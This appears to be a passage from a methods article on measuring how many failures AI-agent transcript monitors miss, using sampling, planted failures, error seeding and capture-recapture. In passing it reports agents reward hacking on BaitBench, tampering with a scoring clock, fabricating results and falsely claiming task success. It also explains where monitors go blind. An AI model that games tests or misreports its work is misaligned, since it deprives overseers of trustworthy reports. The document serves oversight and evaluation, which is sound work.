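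The researchers tested stratification on a different quantity, the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly. They took 8,000 answers by GPT-5.5 to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and grouped them by the confidence the model had stated. The true accuracy was 80.54%. They then simulated 5,000 audits with 200 labels each and measured the typical error:

| How the labels were divided | Typical error, in percentage points |
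|---|---|
| Equally between the strata | 4.56 |
| In proportion to the size of each stratum | 2.46 |
| Neyman allocation, using the true accuracies | 2.41 |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula, so dividing the labels equally was much worse than not stratifying. The high-confidence stratum held most of the answers, and therefore many of the errors, but equal division gave it too few labels. Equal division works well in the archive because the small middling stratum contains most of the missed failures. An owner who doesn't know which situation applies can safely start with proportional allocation, which generally does at least about as well as simple sampling.

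The confidence scores were often badly wrong. On a second test, which used images, all eight models were overconfident, one by almost 60 percentage points. These errors make stratification less useful, but they don't bias the estimate, because the scores only determine which stratum an answer belongs to, and people then label a random sample from every stratum.

The paper also uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a guarantee that holds whatever the failure rates are. This guarantee is reasonable for accuracies around 80% but too loose for rare failures. With 500 transcripts, it ensures only that the estimated failure rate is within about 6 percentage points of the true rate, which in the archive is nearly 600 missed failures in either direction.

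### Confident misses

The method works worst for failures to which the detector gives very low scores. METR's detector based on o4-mini gave a score of 0 to the agent that had replaced the scoring clock. A failure like that falls in the low-score stratum with thousands of clean transcripts, of which the staff read only a small share. The estimate remains unbiased, but most samples will contain no such failure, and a few will contain one that is counted as dozens.

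A recall estimate based only on transcripts that the detector nearly flagged can be too high, because it leaves out missed failures in the low stratum. Blair and Maron similarly sampled documents that narrowly failed to match a search, so they could only say that recall was at most 20%. In the archive, staff who skipped the low stratum would find about 40 missed failures and miss the other 10. If the low stratum had 200 missed failures instead of 10, the staff's estimate would still be 79%, but true recall would be 38%.

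A score from a different model may help, because the detector's own score is least informative about the failures it doesn't recognise. Wei and colleagues formed their strata with RoBERTa, not with the keyword filter they were testing. If the second model scores some of the detector's confident misses highly, the staff will read more of those misses. They still have to sample the transcripts that both models score low.

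The unflagged pile also has to include everything an earlier step removed. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword filter with 70% recall, followed by software with 80% and human reviewers with 75%. If the steps' errors are unrelated, the whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents. Sampling only what the software rejected would leave out the documents the filter had already removed.

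Human reviewers can also miss failures by dismissing correct flags. This is one reason why ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have accepted and rejected. Suppose 15 of the 150 flags that the archive's staff dismissed were real failures. The detector would then have flagged 165 of 215 failures, a recall of 77%, but the owner would know about only 150 of the 215, or 70%.

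Sampling also cannot reveal failures that the staff overlook when they read, so the estimated recall will be too high if they miss any. They are likely to look less carefully if they know that the detector found nothing in a transcript, and Grossman and Cormack consider the possible error from such readers impossible to bound. The owner can reduce this risk by mixing some flagged transcripts into the pile and removing every sign of the detector's verdict. Staff who have already read the 300 flags may recognise those transcripts, so new readers would be better.

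## Testing on failures known by construction

Reading unflagged transcripts is slow because nearly all are clean. The archive's owner can avoid most of that reading by building a test set in which they know where the failures are. They can insert failures into clean transcripts, give an agent a task that tempts it to fail, or have a program check what each run did. The first two methods can produce failures that are rare in the archive, while the third finds every natural failure of one kind.

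### Inserting a failure

The person inserting a failure should start with a transcript that somebody has read and found clean. Otherwise the detector may flag a natural failure and be counted as having found the planted one. A similar problem occurred in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), where researchers planted faults in a driving program and looked for accidents. About a third of the runs had an accident even without a planted fault, so the test sometimes attributed an accident to a planted fault that hadn't caused it. The researchers had to use only faults that were easy to detect.

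The rest of the transcript has to fit the inserted failure. Suppose an editor takes a transcript with a correct $40 refund and changes the amount at step 6 to $90. If the agent's closing message still mentions $40, the detector can find the failure from a contradiction that a natural failure might not contain. The editor can avoid this by rewriting the later steps or rerunning the agent from step 6. Another option is to corrupt something during a live run, as Adeniji and colleagues did with their faulty calculator, and let the agent react. The agent may then correct the problem, so someone has to confirm that a failure followed.

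The editor should also write down where each planted failure is and what is wrong. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They used this data to train and test CriticGPT, a model that comments on errors in code. With these descriptions, raters agreed more often on whether a comment had identified the bug than on more subjective questions, such as whether it contained nitpicks.

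Running the detector several times on the same planted failures is useful because its verdicts can change between runs. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested LLM judges on 504 packets of research claims and relevant evidence, with 553 faults planted in the claims. One judge caught 61.8% of the faults, and another that could use a calculator caught 57.7%. Across five runs, the first judge gave consistent verdicts on 396 packets and the second on only 259. A conventional program caught all 553 faults from the same evidence, so the judges had the information they needed.

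### Estimating the total from planted failures

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. The method, called error seeding, comes from Harlan Mills of IBM. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the formula:

estimated natural failures = planted × natural found / planted found

Suppose the owner plants 100 failures and the detector flags 90 of them. The staff have confirmed 150 natural failures among its other flags, so the formula estimates 100 × 150 / 90, or about 167 natural failures, of which the detector missed about 17. If the archive actually contains 200 natural failures, the detector missed 50, and its recall on natural failures is 75% rather than the 90% measured on planted ones.

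*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval here is 155 to 185 failures, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The formula assumes that planted and natural failures are equally likely to be found, and here they weren't. Of the 100 planted failures, 85 were conspicuous and 15 were quiet, like the kettle refund. In the archive, 60% of the natural failures are quiet. If the owner has recorded the kind of each planted failure, they can apply the formula to each kind separately:

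| Kind | Planted | Planted and flagged | Natural, confirmed | Estimated natural | True natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 85 | 81 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| Quiet | 15 | 9 | 74 | 123 | 120 |

The estimated total is now 203, which gives a recall of 74%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 15 planted quiet failures. The detector caught 9 of them, and the exact interval for that rate is 32% to 84%, so the archive could contain from 88 to 229 quiet failures. The owner should have planted 50 of each kind. If the detector had then caught 31 of the 50 quiet ones, the range would have been about 98 to 157.

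If real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, Mills's model can also give a confidence level that an archive contains no serious failures of a particular kind. Suppose the owner plants 19 database deletions, the detector flags all 19, and nobody finds a real one. The confidence that the archive contains no real deletions is then *S* / (*S* + 1), where *S* is the number planted, which gives 19/20, or 95%. If there were one real deletion, and the detector had missed exactly one of the 20, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that it was the real one. However, an owner who has never seen a real deletion can't check whether real ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

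*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind error seeding. Researchers made 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same job, planting one error in each version. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which supports treating them as roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so splitting failures into kinds, as in the table above, doesn't fully account for differences in difficulty. Planted errors also occasionally corrected natural ones. The researchers found errors by running programs, so the results may not carry over to a language model that reads transcripts.

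### Inviting a failure

Cheating is hard to insert convincingly because it can involve many connected decisions over a long run. It may be easier to create an opportunity to cheat and let an agent take it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tasks, in which an agent must develop a prediction program that scores as high as possible on a public test. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't help on a second test that the agent never sees.

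In the first task, the data come from a number of sources, such as individual devices, and the agent has to predict

value = part predictable from 50 measurements + fixed offset for the device + noise

In the first task, the same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can learn a device's offset by averaging that device's training values instead of predicting the value from the measurements. This doesn't work on the hidden test, which has new devices. The second task's training data contains near-copies of the public test cases. In the third task, the correct answers are coin flips, so a program can score well above 50% only by fitting itself to the public answers.

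The researchers ran seven agents a total of 1,258 times. Two language models judged whether each run contained reward hacking, and 57.1% of their verdicts were yes. Half of the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, but the rule lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The bait produced hundreds of failures without anyone telling the agents to misbehave, whereas METR gave agents that instruction to produce most of the misconduct in MALT.

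But an invitation only guarantees an opportunity to fail, and someone still has to decide whether the agent took it. In BaitBench, the judges could see the hidden test results, which usually make the answer fairly clear. On the coin-flip task, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test for runs labelled as reward hacking and half a point lower for the others. But most of the runs labelled honest did slightly worse on the hidden test too, so the score gap alone doesn't always show whether the agent cheated. The two judges disagreed most on this task, where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. A detector's recall on BaitBench would partly measure its agreement with these judges, which may share some of its errors.

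Anyone who tests a detector on these transcripts should hide the second set of scores from it. The transcripts may still be unusually easy, because the agents often showed signs of recognising the problem. For six of the seven agents, another model judge found such signs in at least 88% of reward-hacking runs. Some agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method. A detector could score well by looking for such remarks and then miss an agent that cheats without commenting on it.

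Provoking failures is also useful when they rarely happen naturally. For *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the researcher wanted at least 10 fabricated results to test on, but 175 ordinary runs produced only 9 hallucinations, 2 of which involved invented inputs. When provoked, the agents produced 26 fabrications. A program caught all of them by recalculating each stated total from the data the agent had received. This is good evidence that the program catches provoked fabrications, but two natural cases are too few to show whether natural fabrications look the same.

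### Checking the outcome by program

Some failures leave a result that a program can check. In the invented archive, a program could compare every refund with the order record and list all refunds of the wrong amount. Suppose it finds 60 transcripts with wrong refunds, and the detector had flagged 37 of them. Recall on wrong refunds is then 62%. This figure has no sampling error for the archive because the program checked every transcript. The failures also occurred naturally. For coding agents, hidden tests can identify failures in the same way.

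The list of failures is complete only for what the program checks. A program that checks only the refund amount would pass an agent that refunded the right amount without the required approval. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites research on a customer-service test in which 27% to 78% of the reported successes broke a procedure. The check can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that half of the 50 tasks in their airline test were faulty.

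Advani used outcome checks to study false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but hasn't. The study used 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a test with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. After each run, a program compares the final state of the simulated environment with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed.

The final state doesn't record what the agent told the customer, so Advani searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "unable". This sorted the failed runs into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups. The list of failed runs is complete by the test's own standard, but the list of false successes is probably missing some of the unclear cases.

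Advani then compared five LLM judges with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect false success from the words in a transcript. When each flagged 10% of transcripts, the classifier had a recall of 72% and the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 13%.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier and the judge seem to have been tested on sets with very different failure rates. At the 10% flag rate, the classifier's precision was 50%, so false successes made up about 7% of its transcripts (precision × flag rate / recall = 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72). The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge's transcripts, since its precision was 58%. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of such a set could catch only 22% of the failures.

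Converting the results to false-positive rates gives a fairer comparison. The judge caught 13% of the false successes at a false-positive rate of about 8%, while the classifier caught 72% at about 5%. The judge was therefore much worse, although the 13% figure makes it look worse than it was.

The classifier's recall is probably lower than 72% on new tasks. Advani reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random failure a higher score than a random success. A coin flip would get 0.5. The classifier scored 0.94 when training and test data included the same tasks, 0.83 on new tasks, and 0.67 when transferred between airline and retail. A recall of 72% at such a low false-positive rate fits the 0.94 much better than the 0.83. The best judge scored 0.64.

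The judges seem to have failed because they relied on the agents' own claims. They rated a task as more likely to be complete if the agent's closing message was confident, whether or not the agent had completed it, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. All five judges are models from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated personal apps. Some agents record whether they think they succeeded, and a program can compare that record with the real outcome, so no word search is needed. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 1,425 were false successes. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but here the judges saw only the sequence of app calls and, in some tests, the task instructions.

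### How planted failures compare with natural ones

Planted failures can be harder to find than the natural ones in a collection. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs their programmers had inserted with bugs that human raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. As is usual with collections of known failures, the natural bugs were only those that people had noticed, so the comparison can't show whether inserted bugs are harder to find than the natural ones nobody noticed.

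Testing on planted failures can also make the wrong detector look better. One version of CriticGPT, trained mainly on inserted bugs, missed far fewer of them than ChatGPT, but it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. It had learned to leave out kinds of errors that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues warn that the inserted bugs are quite different from a language model's natural errors.

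In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a large competition in which seven teams' AI systems searched real software containing both planted and natural security flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. DARPA had first given the number of planted flaws as 70, which would have made the share found 77%, so even a count known by construction is worth checking.

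The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Mills's formula would put the total number of real flaws at 18 × 63 / 54, or 21, in about 54 million lines of code, which is probably far too low. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers made most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old bugs but making them new so that the AI systems couldn't have seen them in training. A few of the 63 were real flaws found during preparation. For 30 of the 63, the systems only had to examine a recent change to the software, of at most 1,407 lines. The changes without a planted flaw ran from 3,200 lines to over a million, so real flaws in them were probably harder to find. Nobody has a complete list of the real flaws, so we can't say what share of them the teams found.

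*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, also measures recall only on planted mistakes. Its detector, which runs on GPT-5, flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. To measure recall, the researchers took five papers that members of the team had co-written and made three copies of each, with six planted mistakes per copy. The detector caught 60% of these 90 mistakes, averaged over three runs.

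If recall on natural mistakes were also 60%, the 60 papers would contain about 438 mistakes (263 / 0.6). The mix of planted mistakes seems to have little effect on this estimate. Recall ranged from 54% on wrong cross-references to 67% on mathematical mistakes, and applying Mills's formula to each kind, using the detector's own counts across all 2,500 papers it read, gives an overall recall of 62%. But unlike the planted mistakes, the natural ones had already got past the papers' authors and reviewers, so they are probably harder to find than planted ones of the same kind. In that case, recall on natural mistakes would be below 60% and the true total above 438.

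In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the planted failures were of different kinds from those that occurred without planting. The planted kinds were loops, chains of tool errors, drift from the goal and corrupted content. In 30 runs with nothing planted, the agent failed in 11. It stopped without an answer in 7, made up a count in 3 and gave an unsupported mixture of search results in 1. Statistical monitors that had done reasonably well on several of the planted kinds caught only one of the three made-up counts and couldn't detect the stops without an answer. A five-line program that checked for a final answer caught all seven of those stops.

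The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of planted failures. In that study, the Gemini judge detected 55% of the failures, while the simulation had assumed 90%. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the corrupted content, so a larger share of goal drift cases would have raised its overall rate.

### Making planted failures more representative

Planted failures are best based on natural ones, especially those from a random sample. The staff can copy what went wrong in a confirmed failure into other transcripts, varying the customer, the amounts and how much the agent says about the failure. They should plant enough of each kind to measure recall on each separately. This method still leaves out kinds of failure that nobody has found yet.

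Planted failures also need to vary in difficulty. McAleese and colleagues let their programmers test each inserted bug on an LLM critic and asked them to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but it would bias a recall estimate for the same critic downward. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has only a 27% chance of being missed at least once in three attempts, so most bugs like this would never enter the test. The staff should use a different model to select planted failures, or keep the easy ones as well.

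The owner should also check whether planted failures are recognisable as planted. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code, which was difficult for small models, though larger ones did better. But a classifier can do this by spotting the bug itself, so a more informative test may be to mix planted failures with confirmed natural ones and ask people or a model which are which. If they can tell, the detector may be using the same clues.

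The most direct check is to compare recall on planted failures with recall on natural failures from a random sample, but this requires many natural failures. The earlier sample of 1,000 transcripts gave an interval of 51% to 91% for recall on natural failures, which includes the 90% measured on planted failures, so the owner couldn't have ruled out that the two were equal.

Without such a check, the owner should call the result "recall on planted failures" and state who planted them, how, and how many of each kind. For the archive, that would be "90 of 100 planted failures, of which 85 were conspicuous". The owner should call a figure based on bait or provocation "recall on provoked failures". With an outcome check on the archive itself, the owner can drop "planted" or "provoked" but must name the kind of failure, as in "recall on wrong refunds". The owner also shouldn't combine recall on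 planted failures and precision on natural ones into a single score. Bianchi and colleagues' 60% and 83%, for example, come from different mistakes in different papers.

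## Comparing what several detectors or reviewers find

Detector A from the earlier examples flagged 300 of the 10,000 transcripts, and 150 of those had a real failure. Suppose the archive's owner runs a second detector, B, on the same transcripts. It flags 200, and the staff confirm failures in 100 of them. The owner still doesn't know how many failures both detectors missed, but can learn more from comparing the two lists than from either list alone.

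### Relative recall

If the archive contains *N* failures, then

recall of A / recall of B = (150 / *N*) / (100 / *N*) = 150 / 100 = 1.5

The unknown number of failures, *N*, cancels, so A's recall is 1.5 times B's no matter how many failures both missed. But this ratio doesn't determine either recall. The recalls are 75% and 50% if the archive contains 200 failures, but 25% and 17% if it contains 600.

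The two lists together set an upper limit on each detector's recall. If detector A finds 150 failures, detector B finds 100, and 75 are on both lists, the detectors have found 150 + 100 − 75 = 175 different failures. A's recall is then at most 150/175, or 86%, and B's is at most 100/175, or 57%.

B may have found fewer failures because it flagged fewer transcripts. Before choosing A, the owner should lower B's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as A, have the staff read the newly flagged transcripts, and compare again. The ratio of 1.5 is exact for this archive if the staff judged both lists by the same definition. For similar transcripts in future, the ratio's 95% interval is about 1.3 to 1.8.

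### Pooling

With several detectors, the owner can merge all the confirmed failures into one list and measure each detector against it. Researchers who evaluate search systems call this pooling. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how it works at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that compares such systems. For each topic, the organisers collect each system's highest-ranked documents, typically the top 100. People judge whether these documents are relevant, and all others count as irrelevant.

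A pool from detectors A and B contains 175 failures. Measured against this pool, A's recall is 86% instead of 75%, and B's is 57% instead of 50%. Both figures are too high by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct.

A detector that didn't contribute to the pool is at a disadvantage. Suppose the owner later tests detector C, which finds 100 of the 175 failures in the pool and 20 of the 25 outside it. Its true recall is 120/200, or 60%, but against the pool it scores 100/175, or 57%, the same as B. The 20 other failures it found count as false alarms. If the staff read C's extra flags and add those 20 failures to the pool, the recalls of A, B and C become 77%, 51% and 62%, and C is ahead of B, as it is in true recall.

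Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined this bias at TREC. He rescored each contributing system after removing the relevant documents that only it had found, as if it had never contributed. According to Buckley and colleagues, the scores changed by an average of 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable but that recall was overestimated, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. According to a summary of his study by NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. A pool of failures could likewise be fair to the detectors overall but leave out most failures of one kind.

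The effect on an unusual system can also be large even when the average is small. Buckley and colleagues studied a later collection with 50 contributing runs. One run found about 405 relevant documents that no other run contributed. It took its search terms from relevant documents in an older collection, while the pool as a whole favoured documents containing words from the topic's title. The run scored only slightly above the median, but without its own contribution to the pool its score would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

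Zobel's test can't reveal this bias when all the contributing systems are similar, because almost no document is unique to one of them. An owner who builds a pool from five prompts for the same model could therefore pass the test with a pool that is still unfair to other detectors. The best remedy is to read a new detector's extra flags. If there are too many to read, the owner can use the method proposed in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, which estimates the bias by leaving out the existing systems one at a time and then adjusts the new system's score.

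Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran into the same problem when evaluating language models in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. They compared nine ways of screening 1,131 abstracts for a literature review: one researcher, a team of four students and seven runs of language models. The results from four of the nine determined which papers the researcher would read in full, and she found 316 eligible papers among those she could obtain. One of the other runs selected 13 abstracts that all four had rejected. When the researchers reread these, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but 2 might have been eligible. They therefore treat recall against the 316 as provisional.

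### Estimating what both detectors missed

Pooling treats everything outside the pool as free of failures. Capture-recapture instead uses the overlap between two lists of failures to estimate how many failures are missing from both. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, but it applies to any search by two or more people or programs.

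Suppose A finds *a* failures, B finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists. If the failures that B found are no easier for A than the rest, A should have found the same share of B's list as of the whole archive:

*m* / *b* = *a* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Mills's error seeding uses the same formula, with the planted failures as one of the lists. If A found 75 of B's 100 failures, A's estimated recall is 75%. The estimated total is 150 × 100 / 75, or 200, which matches the true total.

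When the overlap is small, this estimate tends to be too high, and with no overlap it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's correction solves both problems:

*N* = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula makes almost no difference in the archive, where it also gives 200. It matters more in an example published by USENIX (2015). Someone catches and marks 41 frogs, then catches 62 a week later, 6 of them marked. The simple formula gives a population of 424 frogs, and Chapman's gives 377.

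There is also a formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)² (*m* + 2))

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used this method for two classifiers that had flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 prediction markets, with 30 flagged by both. The estimated total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. For the archive, the interval is 184 to 215 failures, which puts A's recall between 70% and 82%. This range is narrower than the 47% to 93% obtained by reading 500 unflagged transcripts, but it accounts only for chance variation in the overlap and assumes that the two detectors' misses are unrelated.

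Capture-recapture is less useful for rare failures. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* warns that the usual variance formulas often perform poorly in small samples. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) uses searches with only 2 to 15 relevant documents and suggests that capture-recapture may be too crude for totals that low.

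*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which concerns deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the method: the population doesn't change between the two searches, every member is equally likely to be found, the searches are independent, and the lists are matched without mistakes. The owner can satisfy the first by running both detectors on the same transcripts. Matching takes more care, because the staff may count one failure as two if A calls it "wrong amount" and B calls it "policy breach". Fifteen such mistakes would reduce the overlap from 75 to 60 and raise the estimated total from 200 to 250. The staff also have to confirm all the flags first, because the formula would otherwise estimate a mixture of failures and false alarms.

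### Why shared misses make recall look too high

The assumptions of equal difficulty and independence are the hardest to meet. Suppose the overlap is 90 instead of 75. The formula then gives 150 × 100 / 90, or 167 failures, and A's recall appears to be 90%. The archive still contains 200 failures, so A's true recall is still 75%. Together the detectors found 160 different failures, so both missed 40, but the formula estimates that both missed only about 7. The interval, 160 to 173 failures, is also narrower than before, so the estimate looks more precise even though it's less accurate.

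Differences in difficulty are enough to cause much of this error. The archive has 80 conspicuous failures, of which A flagged 76, and 120 quiet ones, of which it flagged 74. Suppose B flagged 70 conspicuous and 30 quiet ones. Even if the two detectors' misses are unrelated within each kind, the expected overlap is

76 × 70 / 80 + 74 × 30 / 120 = 85

The estimated total would then be 176, because both detectors find the conspicuous failures and often miss the quiet ones. The owner can reduce this error by applying the formula to each kind separately. With 66 conspicuous and 19 quiet failures on both lists, the estimates are about 81 conspicuous and 117 quiet failures, or about 197 in total. But two models may also tend to find and miss the same failures within a kind. If five more quiet failures are on both lists, bringing the overlap to 90, the separate estimates add up to only 173.

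The formula can also overestimate the number of failures. If the owner tells B to concentrate on failures that A tends to miss, the overlap may fall to 50, and the formula would estimate 300 failures.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better detectors may therefore make capture-recapture less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

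These percentages cover only questions that both models had already got wrong, so they don't show how often two detectors miss the same failure. The Colombian study is more relevant here: all 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions, though some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. If the models' errors were unrelated, all 15 would have failed together on only about 0.003% of the questions, even if each model had got half of them wrong. At least one model was right on the other 98.4%, so merging the flags of several models can still raise recall, but the merged list also includes every model's false alarms.

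Figalová and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because the models in their study searched for eligible papers and missed some. The table gives Lincoln-Petersen estimates for pairs from that study. For some pairs, the overlap is calculated from the number of distinct papers the two found between them.

| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and student team | 262 and 260 | 212 | 321 |
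| Researcher and GPT-5.4 | 262 and 261 | 216 | 317 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 244 and 261 | 210 | 303 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 260 and 261 | 225 | 302 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 261 and 262 | 247 | 277 |

There were at least 316 eligible papers, so the estimate from the two GPT-5.4 runs is clearly too low. If their misses had been unrelated, the runs would have had about 9 misses in common, but they had 40. The formula puts the first run's recall at 94%, compared with 83% against the full list. Two models from different companies gave a better estimate than two runs of one model, and the two human workflows gave the highest. All five estimates may be too low, since nobody knows how many eligible papers all four deciding workflows missed. The researcher also made the final decision on every paper, which may favour the papers she had selected herself.

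Two runs of the same model can differ enough to look like separate detectors. GPT-5.4's two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 abstracts. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on 50 known security flaws, chosen because models find them on some runs and miss them on others. Running a detector again is therefore a sensible way to catch more failures. But both runs will miss a failure that the model can't recognise, so comparing them won't reveal it.

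The error can be large in other fields too. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes a 1998 estimate of the size of the indexable web, based on the overlap between six search engines. The researchers treated their estimate as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis of the same data allowed for some pages being easier to find than others and gave a total about 2.5 times as large.

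If the owner has good reason to think that two detectors share weaknesses, the capture-recapture estimate is still useful as a minimum for the number of failures. With an overlap of 90, there are probably at least 167 failures, and A's recall is probably at most 90%. The owner can get a better estimate by producing the two lists in ways that are as different as possible, for example with a language model and a program that checks outcomes. Ideally, one list comes from people reading a random sample of transcripts, because whether a transcript is in the sample doesn't depend on how hard its failure is to find. The formula then gives the same recall estimate as the random-sample method described earlier.

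A good check on the estimate is to review a random sample of the transcripts that neither detector flagged. There are about 9,600 of these, and with an overlap of 90 the formula gives an estimate of only 7 failures among them. If that were correct, a sample of 500 would contain two or more failures only about 5% of the time. The unflagged transcripts actually contain 40 failures, so the staff would find two on average in a sample of that size, and finding two strongly suggests that the estimate is too low.

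### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture by having several inspectors look for errors in the same document. Eick and colleagues first used it this way in the early 1990s, but they had no document with a known number of errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Eick's team asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak evidence, because inspectors who all overlook the same errors will find an estimate that is too low plausible.

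Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using data from two experiments at NASA. Six to eight software professionals had read each requirements document, for systems such as a cash machine and satellite ground software. Each document contained 15 to 29 known errors, which its developers had originally made and the experimenters had put back. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, applied six estimators to each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the known totals.

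The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, the estimator they recommended was typically 27% too low, and one estimate from another method was 15 times the true number.

They recommend at least four inspectors and an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimated total is the number of different errors found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number found by only one of the *k* inspectors. If four detectors found 180 different failures, 24 of which only one detector had flagged, the estimated total would be 180 + 24 × 3/4 = 198.

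The NASA inspectors worked separately and had different levels of experience, so they probably shared fewer weaknesses than four prompts for the same language model would. An owner who uses four such prompts would probably underestimate the number of failures by more. More elaborate statistical models, which infer the error rates of several imperfect labellers from their agreement, are also unreliable when the labellers make the same mistakes.

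### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

The missing failures may include kinds that no one has listed. Suppose the staff collect a random sample of 150 failures from the archive and later months' transcripts. At 2% prevalence, this means reading about 7,500 transcripts. They sort the failures into 30 kinds, of which 12 occur once and six occur twice.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of failures:

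12 / 150 = 8%

This works because any of the 150 failures could have been the one the staff found last. That last failure would have been of a new kind only if no other failure in the sample was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 150, or 8%. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 14%. If the staff continued, they could expect at most about four of the next 50 failures to be of kinds they haven't seen.

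An estimator called Chao1 gives the number of kinds, including the unseen ones:

kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42

That leaves about 12 kinds to find. The formula would be about right if all the rare kinds were equally common. If some are much rarer than others, there are more unseen kinds than it estimates, so 42 is a low estimate. The estimate is also unstable when few kinds occur twice. With one such kind instead of six, the formula would give 102. Briand and colleagues found the same weakness in related estimators by Chao, which had some of the smallest typical errors but occasionally produced extreme overestimates.

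Both figures depend on how finely the staff divide the failures. If they put all 12 one-off failures into a category called "other", no kind occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls to 0% and the Chao1 estimate to 19 kinds, although the archive is unchanged. The staff should give every failure in "other" its own description before anyone calculates these figures.

The sample must also be random. If the staff used detector A's 150 confirmed flags instead, the 8% would be the chance that A's next confirmed flag is of a new kind. Kinds that A never flags would be missing from the calculation. The 8% also doesn't measure severity. A kind of failure in which an agent deletes a database could make up only 1 in 1,000 failures, and it would then have only a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 150.

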